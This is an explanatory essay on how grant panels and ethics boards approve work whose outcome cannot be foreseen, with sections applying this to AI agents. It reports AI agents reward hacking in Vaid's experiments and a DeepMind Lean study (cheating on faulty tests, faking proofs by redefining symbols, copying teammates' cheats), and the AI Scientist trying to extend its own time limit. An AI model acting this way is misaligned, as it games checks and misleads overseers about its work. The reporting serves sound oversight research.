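# Approving Plans Whose Outcomes Cannot Be Foreseen

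## What an approver decides when the outcome is unknown

Many kinds of work need permission before they begin. Grant panels decide which research to fund, ethics boards decide whether a study on people may start, and in many engineering firms a review board must approve changes to a running system. The approver is the person or body that gives this permission, and the proposer is the person, team or AI system that puts forward the plan and would carry it out.

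In routine cases, the approver can predict the result well enough to judge the plan by it. People do exploratory work because nobody knows the result, so approvers judge it by the quality of the idea, the applicant's record, the precautions, and how easily someone could undo the work. These are proxies, which the approver can check now and use in place of the outcome. Their reliability matters for AI too, because companies now give long tasks to AI systems whose plans the people in charge do not always understand.

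### A compound and its reviewers

Suppose a hospital laboratory has made a new compound that slows the scarring of lung tissue in cell cultures. The laboratory wants to try it in a few patients, but no one has ever taken it. Three bodies have to approve the trial.

The grant panel asks whether this team could obtain the finding and whether it would be worth the money. If the compound does nothing, the panel loses the grant money and little else. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) compares such spending to the price of a lottery ticket: the funder pays it to take part, and it is separate from any loss the work itself might cause. A panel can therefore accept a high chance of failure if the possible finding is valuable enough.

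The ethics board protects the patients by asking whether the risks to them are acceptable given what they and others stand to gain, and whether they would be accepting those risks knowingly. The board worries much less about a high chance that the compound does nothing than about a small chance that it destroys someone's liver. The safety reviewer asks only whether the laboratory can make, store and dispose of the compound without injuring its staff or the neighbours, and may reject a promising drug because it gives off toxic vapour.

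None of the three bodies decides whether the compound works, and they do not all mean the same thing by "risk". Franzoni and Stephan note that ethics protocols use the word in a preventive sense, for the possibility of something bad, while funders who say they want risky research use it in a speculative sense, for work that may produce excellent results or none. The same project can therefore be high-risk to the funder's panel and low-risk to the ethics board.

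Approvers who cannot know the outcome can check a few proxies instead. The panel judges the idea and the people behind it, and tends to mark down the most novel proposals. A process check examines how the laboratory will work rather than what it will produce. It covers the consent forms, the dose calculations and who is on call at night. Reversibility is how far someone with the power to do so can restore the earlier state, as when a drug clears from the blood within hours. Under staged commitment, the approver agrees to one step at a time. For example, the second patient gets a dose only after the first has stayed well. A tripwire is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that halts the work or returns it to the approver. When it is written into a trial plan with its measurement and threshold, it becomes a stopping rule. Approved limits are bounds, such as a maximum dose, within which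 the laboratory may act without asking again. To go beyond them, it must request an amendment, which somebody must review.

### Kinds of not knowing

"We do not know how this will turn out" can mean several things, and a proxy that helps with one may be useless against another. Engineers who analyse risk break a decision into three parts, which Franzoni and Stephan borrow for science: what can happen, how likely it is, and what it would be worth or cost. Decision theory combines the parts into an expected utility,

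p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where each u is the value of one possible outcome and each p its probability. For a throw of dice, or an illness with a well-recorded death rate, an approver can fill in the whole line.

Sometimes an approver knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of two urns. One holds half red marbles and half black. One expert says the other urn is all red, and another says it is all black. Someone who trusted both experts equally would put the chance of drawing red at one half for either urn. People still prefer the first urn, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The laboratory's ethics board is in this position if related drugs are known to injure the liver and specialists disagree about how often the new one would.

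In other cases nobody can list the possible outcomes, so the formula fails before anyone estimates probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, and stressed that people often cannot even sketch the possible outcomes. IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, is an example. Neutrinos are almost massless particles that cross space nearly undisturbed, and the physicist Francis Halzen proposed using deep polar ice to detect them. In 1988 the US National Science Foundation gave his team $50,000 to study the ice. The team expected clear ice at around 500 metres but was wrong by about 1,000 metres, so bubbles in the ice kept an early instrument from doing its intended job. That instrument turned out to be the most sensitive supernova detector on the planet. "We had no idea what we were doing, and so this was real research," Halzen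 said later.

Franzoni and Stephan think an approver still has useful information in such cases. An expert can usually name a finite set of outcomes for a given project. Surprises are also partly foreseeable as a class, since new instruments tend to produce them, so a board can know that surprises are likely without being able to name one. For the compound, the surprise might be an immune reaction that no animal showed.

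In the remaining case, the proposer describes the plan in full but the approver still cannot judge it. The approver lacks the knowledge to fill in the formula, though the proposer or a better-informed reviewer might do so easily. Suppose the laboratory submits a dosing schedule, worked out by software, that changes from hour to hour. The ethics board has every number but cannot tell whether the schedule is ingenious or dangerous.

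An approver can no longer assume, as reviewers once could, that they know about as much as the applicant. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that human experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the questions on GPQA, a doctoral-level test in physics, chemistry and biology, while the leading AI model answers about 94%. Exam questions differ from plans, and the Forum calls the comparison imperfect.

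Even experts can pass a bad method when the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that asked an AI system to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The system should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the error when they reviewed the steps, because they knew how the analysis should be done. An approver without that knowledge could have read the same steps and missed it.

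### The two errors

An approver can err by approving harmful work or by refusing valuable work. Cancer immunotherapy, which turns the patient's immune system against a tumour, presented both risks within a few years. Some researchers were developing antibodies that switched on stimulating receptors of the immune system, and several of these caused serious side effects, some of them life-threatening in healthy people. James Allison's plan sounded similar, but his antibody would block a receptor that holds the immune response back. Clinicians had become sceptical of the whole field, and pharmaceutical companies were not interested. Allison went ahead with a small biotechnology firm, and in 2011 the resulting drug became the first of its class approved in the US. An approver who had judged all such antibodies by the worst of them would have prevented real injuries, but would also have stopped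 a treatment that later earned Allison a share of a Nobel Prize.

Wrongly approving a plan also tends to leave more evidence than wrongly refusing one. A patient harmed by a trial can complain, and there will be an inquiry, but nobody complains about a drug that does not exist. One of the few well-documented cases of refusal is that of Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA underlies two of the main Covid-19 vaccines. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) recounts that she submitted more than 20 grant applications, repeatedly failed to get the work funded, and lost her faculty position at the University of Pennsylvania. Her later collaborator Drew Weissman paid for part of their early research from a grant not directly connected to messenger RNA. In 2005 they published a way to get the molecule past the body's immune defences. Two years later, reviewers of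 another of her applications still found "insufficient preliminary data".

Franzoni and colleagues say that nobody can know what earlier funding would have produced, and Karikó's first applications may have failed because she had not yet solved the immune problem. The case still shows that demanding evidence of success most disadvantages work that needs money to produce that evidence.

An approver who refused every plan with an unforeseeable outcome would avoid the more visible error but give up a great deal, because a few research projects bring large advances, though most bring modest ones or none. A funder who insisted on foresight would be left with projects such as Cochrane reviews, which pool existing trials of a treatment and are almost certain to end in a publication. Franzoni and Stephan argue that outright losses are rare because research that fails usually leaves things as they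 were. They acknowledge, however, that losses are rare partly because ethics boards and safety rules remove the dangerous projects first. Refusal is worth much more where one failure can kill someone or spread beyond the place where it began.

### AI agents as proposers

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and software with access to files, programs and outside services carries it out. Passi and Singh stress that the user delegates discretion as well as labour, since the agent decides how to do the job. The agent's strategy is novel when it has no close precedent, so the approver cannot judge it by how similar plans turned out. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016 and which expert commentators first took for a mistake.

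METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can do, which is different from the time they spend working alone. Its "50% time horizon", described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's older set of tasks gave no reliable values above 16 hours. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

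METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents finished research tasks delegated by the company's staff without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

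Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. At the start of the year, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had stopped approving each action and were watching for problems instead.

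Agents are still much weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models samples of its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the first of the company's *Research acceleration* reports (September 2026). The approver is therefore still a human, who has to judge plans from agents that work fast but unevenly.

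### A yardstick for the proxies

A proxy that serves a grant panel well may fail an engineer who supervises twenty agents. Four questions, which come from no regulation or published standard, serve here as a common yardstick:

1. Does harm show in time to act on it?
2. Is the signal out of the proposer's control?
3. Does the approver have the time and knowledge to read it?
4. Can someone still stop the work?

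A single "no" can make a proxy worthless, however good the other answers are. Passi and Singh list what someone overseeing agents needs: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. The yardstick adds a separate test of whether the proposer can alter the evidence.

Harm from the laboratory's compound could appear in time to stop the doses, or years too late for any stopping rule to help. Damaged liver cells release enzymes that a blood test detects within days, but a tumour might not appear for ten years. Some agent errors give no sign at all. The fruit-fly researchers told Passi and Singh about an error that shifts every label by one video frame. It arises when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. The code runs and the graphs look plausible, but each label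 may describe the wrong moment.

The patients' blood goes to an outside laboratory so that the people carrying out the plan don't control the signal. Sakana AI met the same problem in 2024 with The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from idea to write-up. When experiments ran past the time limit its makers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The attempt can be explained without malice, since the limit kept the system from finishing experiments and was written in code that it could try to change.

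A complete record of what agents did is little help to an approver who has ten minutes. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 45 hours of activity for one person to keep track of.

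Stopping the work takes someone with the authority and the means to do it, at a point when stopping still helps. A doctor who withholds the next dose of the compound cannot take back the last one, and an agent's owner, who can end a run at any moment, cannot recall an email the agent has already sent to a customer. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined as irreversible. That share is a poor guide to the damage, since one such action can matter more than all the others in a run.

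## How grant panels judge the idea and the person behind it

When the hospital laboratory applies for money to test its compound, the grant panel can read the idea and look up what the applicants have done before. The panel can't tell from either what the compound will do in a patient, but it still has to rank the application against many others. Researchers can check how well panels judge by comparing the scores, which funders have kept for decades, with the results.

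### From application to award

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, decides in two stages. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three scientists from a review group first write separate critiques of each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The group normally discusses only the better-scoring half. After the discussion, every member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and the average becomes the final score. NIH converts many of these scores into percentiles, so an application at the 5th percentile ranks among the best 5%.

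In the second stage, NIH staff weigh the scores and critiques against priorities and budget, then recommend to the directors which applications to fund. Some NIH institutes used to publish a payline, the percentile cutoff for applications they expected to fund. A new funding strategy bars them from doing so, which NIH (2026) admits could make it harder for applicants to judge their chances.

Grant panels openly consider the applicant's record. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) lists five criteria that NIH gave its reviewers. Three concern the project (significance, innovation and approach), and the other two concern the investigator and the institution.

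Competition for NIH grants has become severe. DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous biomedical researcher, writes in the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that about 13% of applications were funded in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%. The percentile needed for near-certain funding tightened from roughly the 9th to the 4th. Reviewers are also short of time. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review in a single round, and most review groups will discuss only 30–35% of theirs.

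### What the scores predict

Panels do seem able to predict, to some extent, which grants will produce more influential work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of about 130,000 funded NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse than average was linked to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. The link held among applicants with similar publication records and institutions, so the reviewers had apparently noticed things in the proposals that were not on the applicants' CVs.

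*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since weaker applications are now seldom funded. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were randomly chosen from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

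Both results can be true. A funder that makes thousands of awards gains from an average difference of 15%, but citations vary so much between grants that this difference hardly helps a panel choose between two good applications. Fang and colleagues also excluded the weak applications, which are the easy ones to tell apart. They found that only grants at the 2nd percentile or better drew significantly more citations than the rest. If DrugMonkey is right about the current funding cutoff, it falls just inside the range where scores are least informative.

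Neither analysis could include the applications that NIH turned down, and citations are a rough measure of worth. Even the weak link between scores and citations in the second analysis may be partly due to timing. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines tightened, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

Panels predict poorly partly because reviewers disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81–82% of the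 poorer applications deserved funding, but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

Choosing different reviewers may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that the possible causes of disagreement they examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, had mostly small effects. A funder may not want to remove all the disagreement. According to *Registered report protocol*, no reviewer has a complete overview of a field, so a statistician and a lung specialist ought to find different faults in the compound trial.

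### The price of being new or risky

In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a medical school. They recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 proposals on an endocrine-related disease. Each evaluator was randomly assigned about 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. The researchers measured novelty using the keywords that describe medical papers. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword combinations had never appeared in a literature of over 22 million records.

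Each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places among the 150. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the drop. Boudreau and colleagues found little sign that evaluators were protecting their own work from rivals. They think evaluators had trouble judging ideas far from what they knew. Because proposals were assigned at random, the drop can't be explained by harsh evaluators happening to get the novel ones, but the novel proposals may still have been worse. The team used several statistical checks for that, but couldn't compare the projects' actual results because not all 150 were carried out.

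Azoulay and Greenblatt studied decisions with more at stake. When an NIH research grant ends, its holder can compete for another round of funding. They followed 103,164 rounds between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. They compared the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth on four measures, all drawn from the papers that the earlier round had produced.

| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest |
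|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Topics that no comparable grant-holder is studying | 4.0 points lower |

Investigators who changed direction faced a similar penalty even if they had announced the change in their original proposal and the panel had funded it. An approver can thus accept a risk at the start and later mark the proposer down for taking it.

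Novelty by itself, however, was associated with a higher chance of renewal in these data, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. But Boudreau's evaluators read untested ideas from people they could not identify, whereas NIH's reviewers had published results from investigators who had already won a grant. New work may be easier to admire once somebody has shown that it can be done. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that even a cautious funder has reason to favour "safe" novelty, which looks original but is unlikely to fail.

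Their figures describe an association. They could not see rejected first applications, and they had to assume that a project risky in one round would be risky in the next. Some investigators may never have applied for renewal, but the sample's renewal rate for 2015 was close to NIH's success rate for renewal applications, which suggests that most do apply.

The European Research Council began in 2007 with a mission statement that encouraged "high risk/high gain" proposals, and it told its panels not to shy away from risk. By 2013 it had funded about 4,400 of the roughly 43,000 applications it had received. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, looked at what applicants had published before they applied. Those with highly novel papers were still less likely to win, even among researchers who had papers in the most-cited 1% of their field,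 and the penalty was larger for early-career applicants. In this case the panels were marking applicants down for their past work.

### Whether the panels are wrong

Panels are not necessarily wrong to fund risky proposals less often. Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own ideas, and a strict panel may be correcting for that. Riskier research is also not always more valuable. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of the Human Genome Project, which was both very likely to succeed and very valuable. They say the case against the panels is less obvious than practising scientists believe, but offer two reasons to think the penalty for risk is too high.

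The penalty tends to be larger for new investigators and in novel areas of research, and smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Yet a panel knows least about newcomers and new fields, so it has the least reason to be confident that their risks will fail. However, the penalty grew with novelty on only two of the four measures, and the estimates for academy members are imprecise because there were few of them.

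The other reason comes from a test used in the economics of discrimination. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects they fund should turn out better than the safe ones. Later patents cited the riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, but the result for extreme outcomes reversed once Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for how productive the earlier round had been. A known weakness of the test is that a few spectacular successes can raise the average of the funded projects even if the ones that narrowly missed would have failed. It is well established that risky projects face a penalty in NIH renewals, but not that NIH would gain by removing it.

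### Funding people, champions and lotteries

A funder that distrusts its panels' judgement of projects can back a person for longer and ask for less proof. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, supports investigators for seven years and gives less weight to preliminary data. The mosquito researcher Leslie Vosshall has said that it funded her for something "bold and new" with no preliminary data. NIH's reviewers had held a lack of such data against Katalin Karikó. In 2011, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists on NIH grants. According to a summary by Veugelers and colleagues, the Howard Hughes group used more novel keywords and had more hits and more flops.

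The comparison cannot show which part of the arrangement mattered. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute may have picked bolder people, or its longer grants and patience with early failure may have made them bolder. Long, generous grants alone do not seem to be enough to increase risk-taking. European Research Council grants last five years and average about €2 million, yet Veugelers and colleagues found no significant rise in risk-taking among established researchers who won one. Early-career winners did take more risks than applicants rejected at the second stage, but partly because the rejected applicants had become more cautious.

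Panels could also change how they combine scores. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 1, 1 and 7, and another 3, 3 and 2. On NIH's scale, where 1 is best, the second has the better average, although two reviewers thought the first could hardly be improved. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest giving more weight to such enthusiasm, since reviewers are likely to disagree most about risky work. But the reviewer who gave the 7 may have been the only one to notice a fatal flaw.

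Fang and colleagues propose that funders stop ranking good applications. Reviewers would identify the best 20%, and the funder would then choose among them by lottery or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants when they wrote. A partial lottery spares reviewers from making distinctions they cannot make reliably, and a famous name gives no advantage in the draw. But reviewers still decide who enters, so a proposal marked down for being novel may never reach the draw.

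In August 2026, NIH proposed to report only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed", and to withhold the final score even from the staff who choose what to fund. It argued that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) replied that scores can still separate an application near the top of a group from one near the bottom, and that hiding them would give administrative priorities more influence. Like a lottery, the proposal would remove some false precision, but officials would make the choices that a lottery leaves to chance.

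### Why a panel can afford to be wrong

Such weak prediction would be alarming in most kinds of approval. A grant panel can live with it because a failed project usually costs no more than the grant, and paying in stages can lower even that. A funder also holds many projects at once. Suppose it backs fifty, each with a 5% chance of an important result. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

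1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The funder does not need to know which of the fifty projects will succeed. But if all fifty succeed or fail together based on one shared assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of any success is still only 5%.

The scientist has no such protection. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that losing a grant can close a laboratory and end a career, which is one reason applicants may choose safer projects before any panel sees their ideas.

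Some work by AI agents resembles a grant in that failure loses only what was put in. If an agent searches for a mathematical proof on an isolated machine and fails, only computing time is lost, so its owner can start many such searches without understanding any of them. An agent that can change a hospital's records or write to its patients can do harm beyond the computing time it uses. The approver then needs some reason to trust the agent, and for human proposers part of that reason is who they are.

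### What a record is worth for an AI agent

An approver can use a human's record to judge their skill, but the record also gives the human something to lose. The doctor who runs the compound trial has passed examinations, and a medical board can take away her licence. If she falsifies a result, her colleagues will hear about it. These sanctions work partly by deterrence, because she knows that her next application will be under the same name.

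This works poorly for an AI agent. The approver can shut down a run or refuse to use the model again, but it is far from clear that this prospect deters the agent as sanctions deter a doctor. The company that built or deployed the agent can lose customers, pay damages or lose a licence if the law requires one. These threats usefully give people a reason to test the agent and restrict what it can access, but the approver cannot judge from them whether today's plan is sound.

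A model version can in one respect build a better record than any person, because its developer can run it thousands of times on similar tasks without changing it. Suppose it completes 300 independent tasks without causing harm. If its true rate of harm were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably lower. But it could still be one in 500, which would mean about 20 harmful tasks in 10,000.

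That calculation holds only if the next task resembles the last 300. A new version of the model needs a new record, and so may the same version if it gets different tools or instructions. The other agents a model works with also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see what happens when agents can read each other's work. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a measure but is not what the designers wanted. Here it meant cheating on programming problems that had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

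Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An approver who had relied on the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often the same model cheated in teams.

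Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A model's record can therefore be informative, but Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Another team had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself.

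One experiment comes close to testing sanctions. Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. The share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Most agents still copied the cheat, and it may be attractive simply because it shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot.

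Warnings from other agents were more effective if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

### Many copies, few witnesses

An approver might hope to make up for a thin record by asking several agents whether a plan is safe. The value of their agreement depends on how far they make the same mistakes. If n reviewers are equally reliable and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, averaging their judgements is worth only as much as

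n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Copies of one model share their training and everything it left out, so their errors are likely to overlap more than those of a statistician and a lung specialist. The disagreement that makes grant panels so hard to predict at least suggests that their members do not all go wrong together.

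Copies can still be useful for checking a specific rule. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer was the same model as the agents whose code it read, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The violation was visible in the code. Agreement among copies means much less when they have also seen the same example. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. An approver who counted votes in such a network could mistake one agent's influence for a consensus.

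Something similar has happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, and it saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

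In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether an agent was influenced to cheat or was already inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up forbidden methods from a message board, and notes that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because he decided which agents would see a cheat.

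A shared record is difficult for an approver to use because it is both evidence about the agents and an influence on them. Starting afresh helps somewhat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% who cheated after an empty record. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible is not enough. After the AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

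## How ethics boards check the process of open-ended research

An ethics board has to judge each study before anyone knows the result, mainly by checking its process. Unlike a grant panel, it can't rely on successes in some projects to offset failures in others, because forty-nine healthy patients do not make up for one injured in a trial.

In the United States, institutional review boards do this work. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces them to a 1974 law. Congress passed it after the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, and did not offer the sick men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

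### What a board has to find

The rules for federally funded research go by the name of the Common Rule, because many agencies share them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has them in part 46 of title 45. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before it approves a study it must determine that every one of these requirements holds:

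| Requirement | What it could mean for the lung compound |
|---|---|
| The researchers minimise risk through sound design and, where appropriate, use procedures the patients would undergo anyway | The team takes its blood samples at routine visits |
| The risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge | A small chance of liver injury may be acceptable to someone whose lungs are failing |
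| The selection of subjects is equitable | The team does not recruit only patients who need the payment |
| The researchers will seek informed consent | Patients learn that nobody has taken the compound before |
| The researchers document consent, or the board has grounds to waive the paperwork | Each patient signs a form |
| Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data for safety | A doctor reads the liver tests as they arrive |
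| Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy | The team stores names apart from results |

If some of the subjects are vulnerable to pressure, as children and prisoners are, the plan must contain extra safeguards for them.

A board has to predict what a study will yield only when it weighs risks against benefits. It can check most of the other requirements on paper before the first dose. When boards weigh risks and benefits, the rules tell them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. For example, if the compound works, insurers might stop paying for an older treatment that suits some patients better, but the board cannot count that as a risk of the trial.

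Leaving out harm from the later use of a study's findings spares the board from judging the part of the outcome it is least able to foresee. It also makes the weighing lopsided, because the board still counts the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour. On a plain reading, a board reviewing research on a dangerous virus would consider the volunteers' safety. It would not consider the chance that someone uses the published results to make a weapon, so that risk would go unexamined unless someone else took it up.

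The rules also cover unknown risks. Before patients consent to a trial, researchers must, where appropriate, tell them that the treatment may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Researchers must also tell them that they will be informed of significant new findings that might change their minds about staying in the trial.

The chair or one experienced member can approve many studies that pose no more than minimal risk without a vote of the full board. Only the full board can reject a study. This prevents one overly cautious reviewer from blocking harmless work, but a careless reviewer could still approve a study that should have been rejected.

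### After the approval

When a study needs the full board's approval, the board normally reviews it again at least once a year, and more often if the risk is higher. This continuing review can end once the researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. Low-risk studies that qualify for review by a single member usually don't need continuing review.

Problems can arise in a drug trial between yearly reviews, so each board must also have written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that put subjects or others at risk. The reports go to the board, the institution's officials and the government. The duty covers problems nobody listed in advance, so if a patient had an immune reaction to the compound, the laboratory would have to report it even if no animal had shown such a reaction and no document had mentioned one. The board can suspend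 or end a study associated with unexpected serious harm. Between reviews, the researchers must keep to the approved plan and request an amendment before they change it, unless a patient is in immediate danger.

Most of what a board learns this way comes from the people it is checking, a problem the rules partly address. A board must decide which projects need another source to confirm that nothing material has changed, and it may send someone to observe the research or the consent process.

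An ethics board's powers protect participants only if the board uses them. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas. He had spent 22 days with fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew of them. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), concluded that the board had repeatedly broken the rules and had not supervised the trial adequately. The man was visibly ill for three weeks, which would have given a competent supervisor time to intervene.

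### When the plan emerges during the work

Ethnographers study people by spending time among them, often for years. Suppose an anthropologist wants to spend a year on a hospital's lung ward to learn how patients decide whether to join trials. The ethics board's application form has boxes for the people she will talk to and the questions she will ask, but she can't complete either. Some of the patients have not fallen ill yet, and her questions in the second month will depend on what she hears in the first.

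In Relias Media's *Ethnography proposals pose problems for IRBs*, Rena Lederman, an anthropologist who sits on Princeton's review panel, says that ethnographic proposals look "incomplete" to boards because the people under study help to shape the research and it has no clear beginning or end. Some ethnographers fill the gap with mock-up questions that they will almost surely drop once they arrive. Lederman stops short of calling this lying, but says it is artificial and leaves boards misinformed about what ethnographers do. It may be worse than leaving the section blank, because the board believes it has checked how the work will go when it has only checked a document written to satisfy it.

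The boards also have a reason to ask for specifics. Donald Robotham, an anthropologist on the City University of New York's board, says many members feel they cannot otherwise carry out their legal duty to protect people from undue risk.

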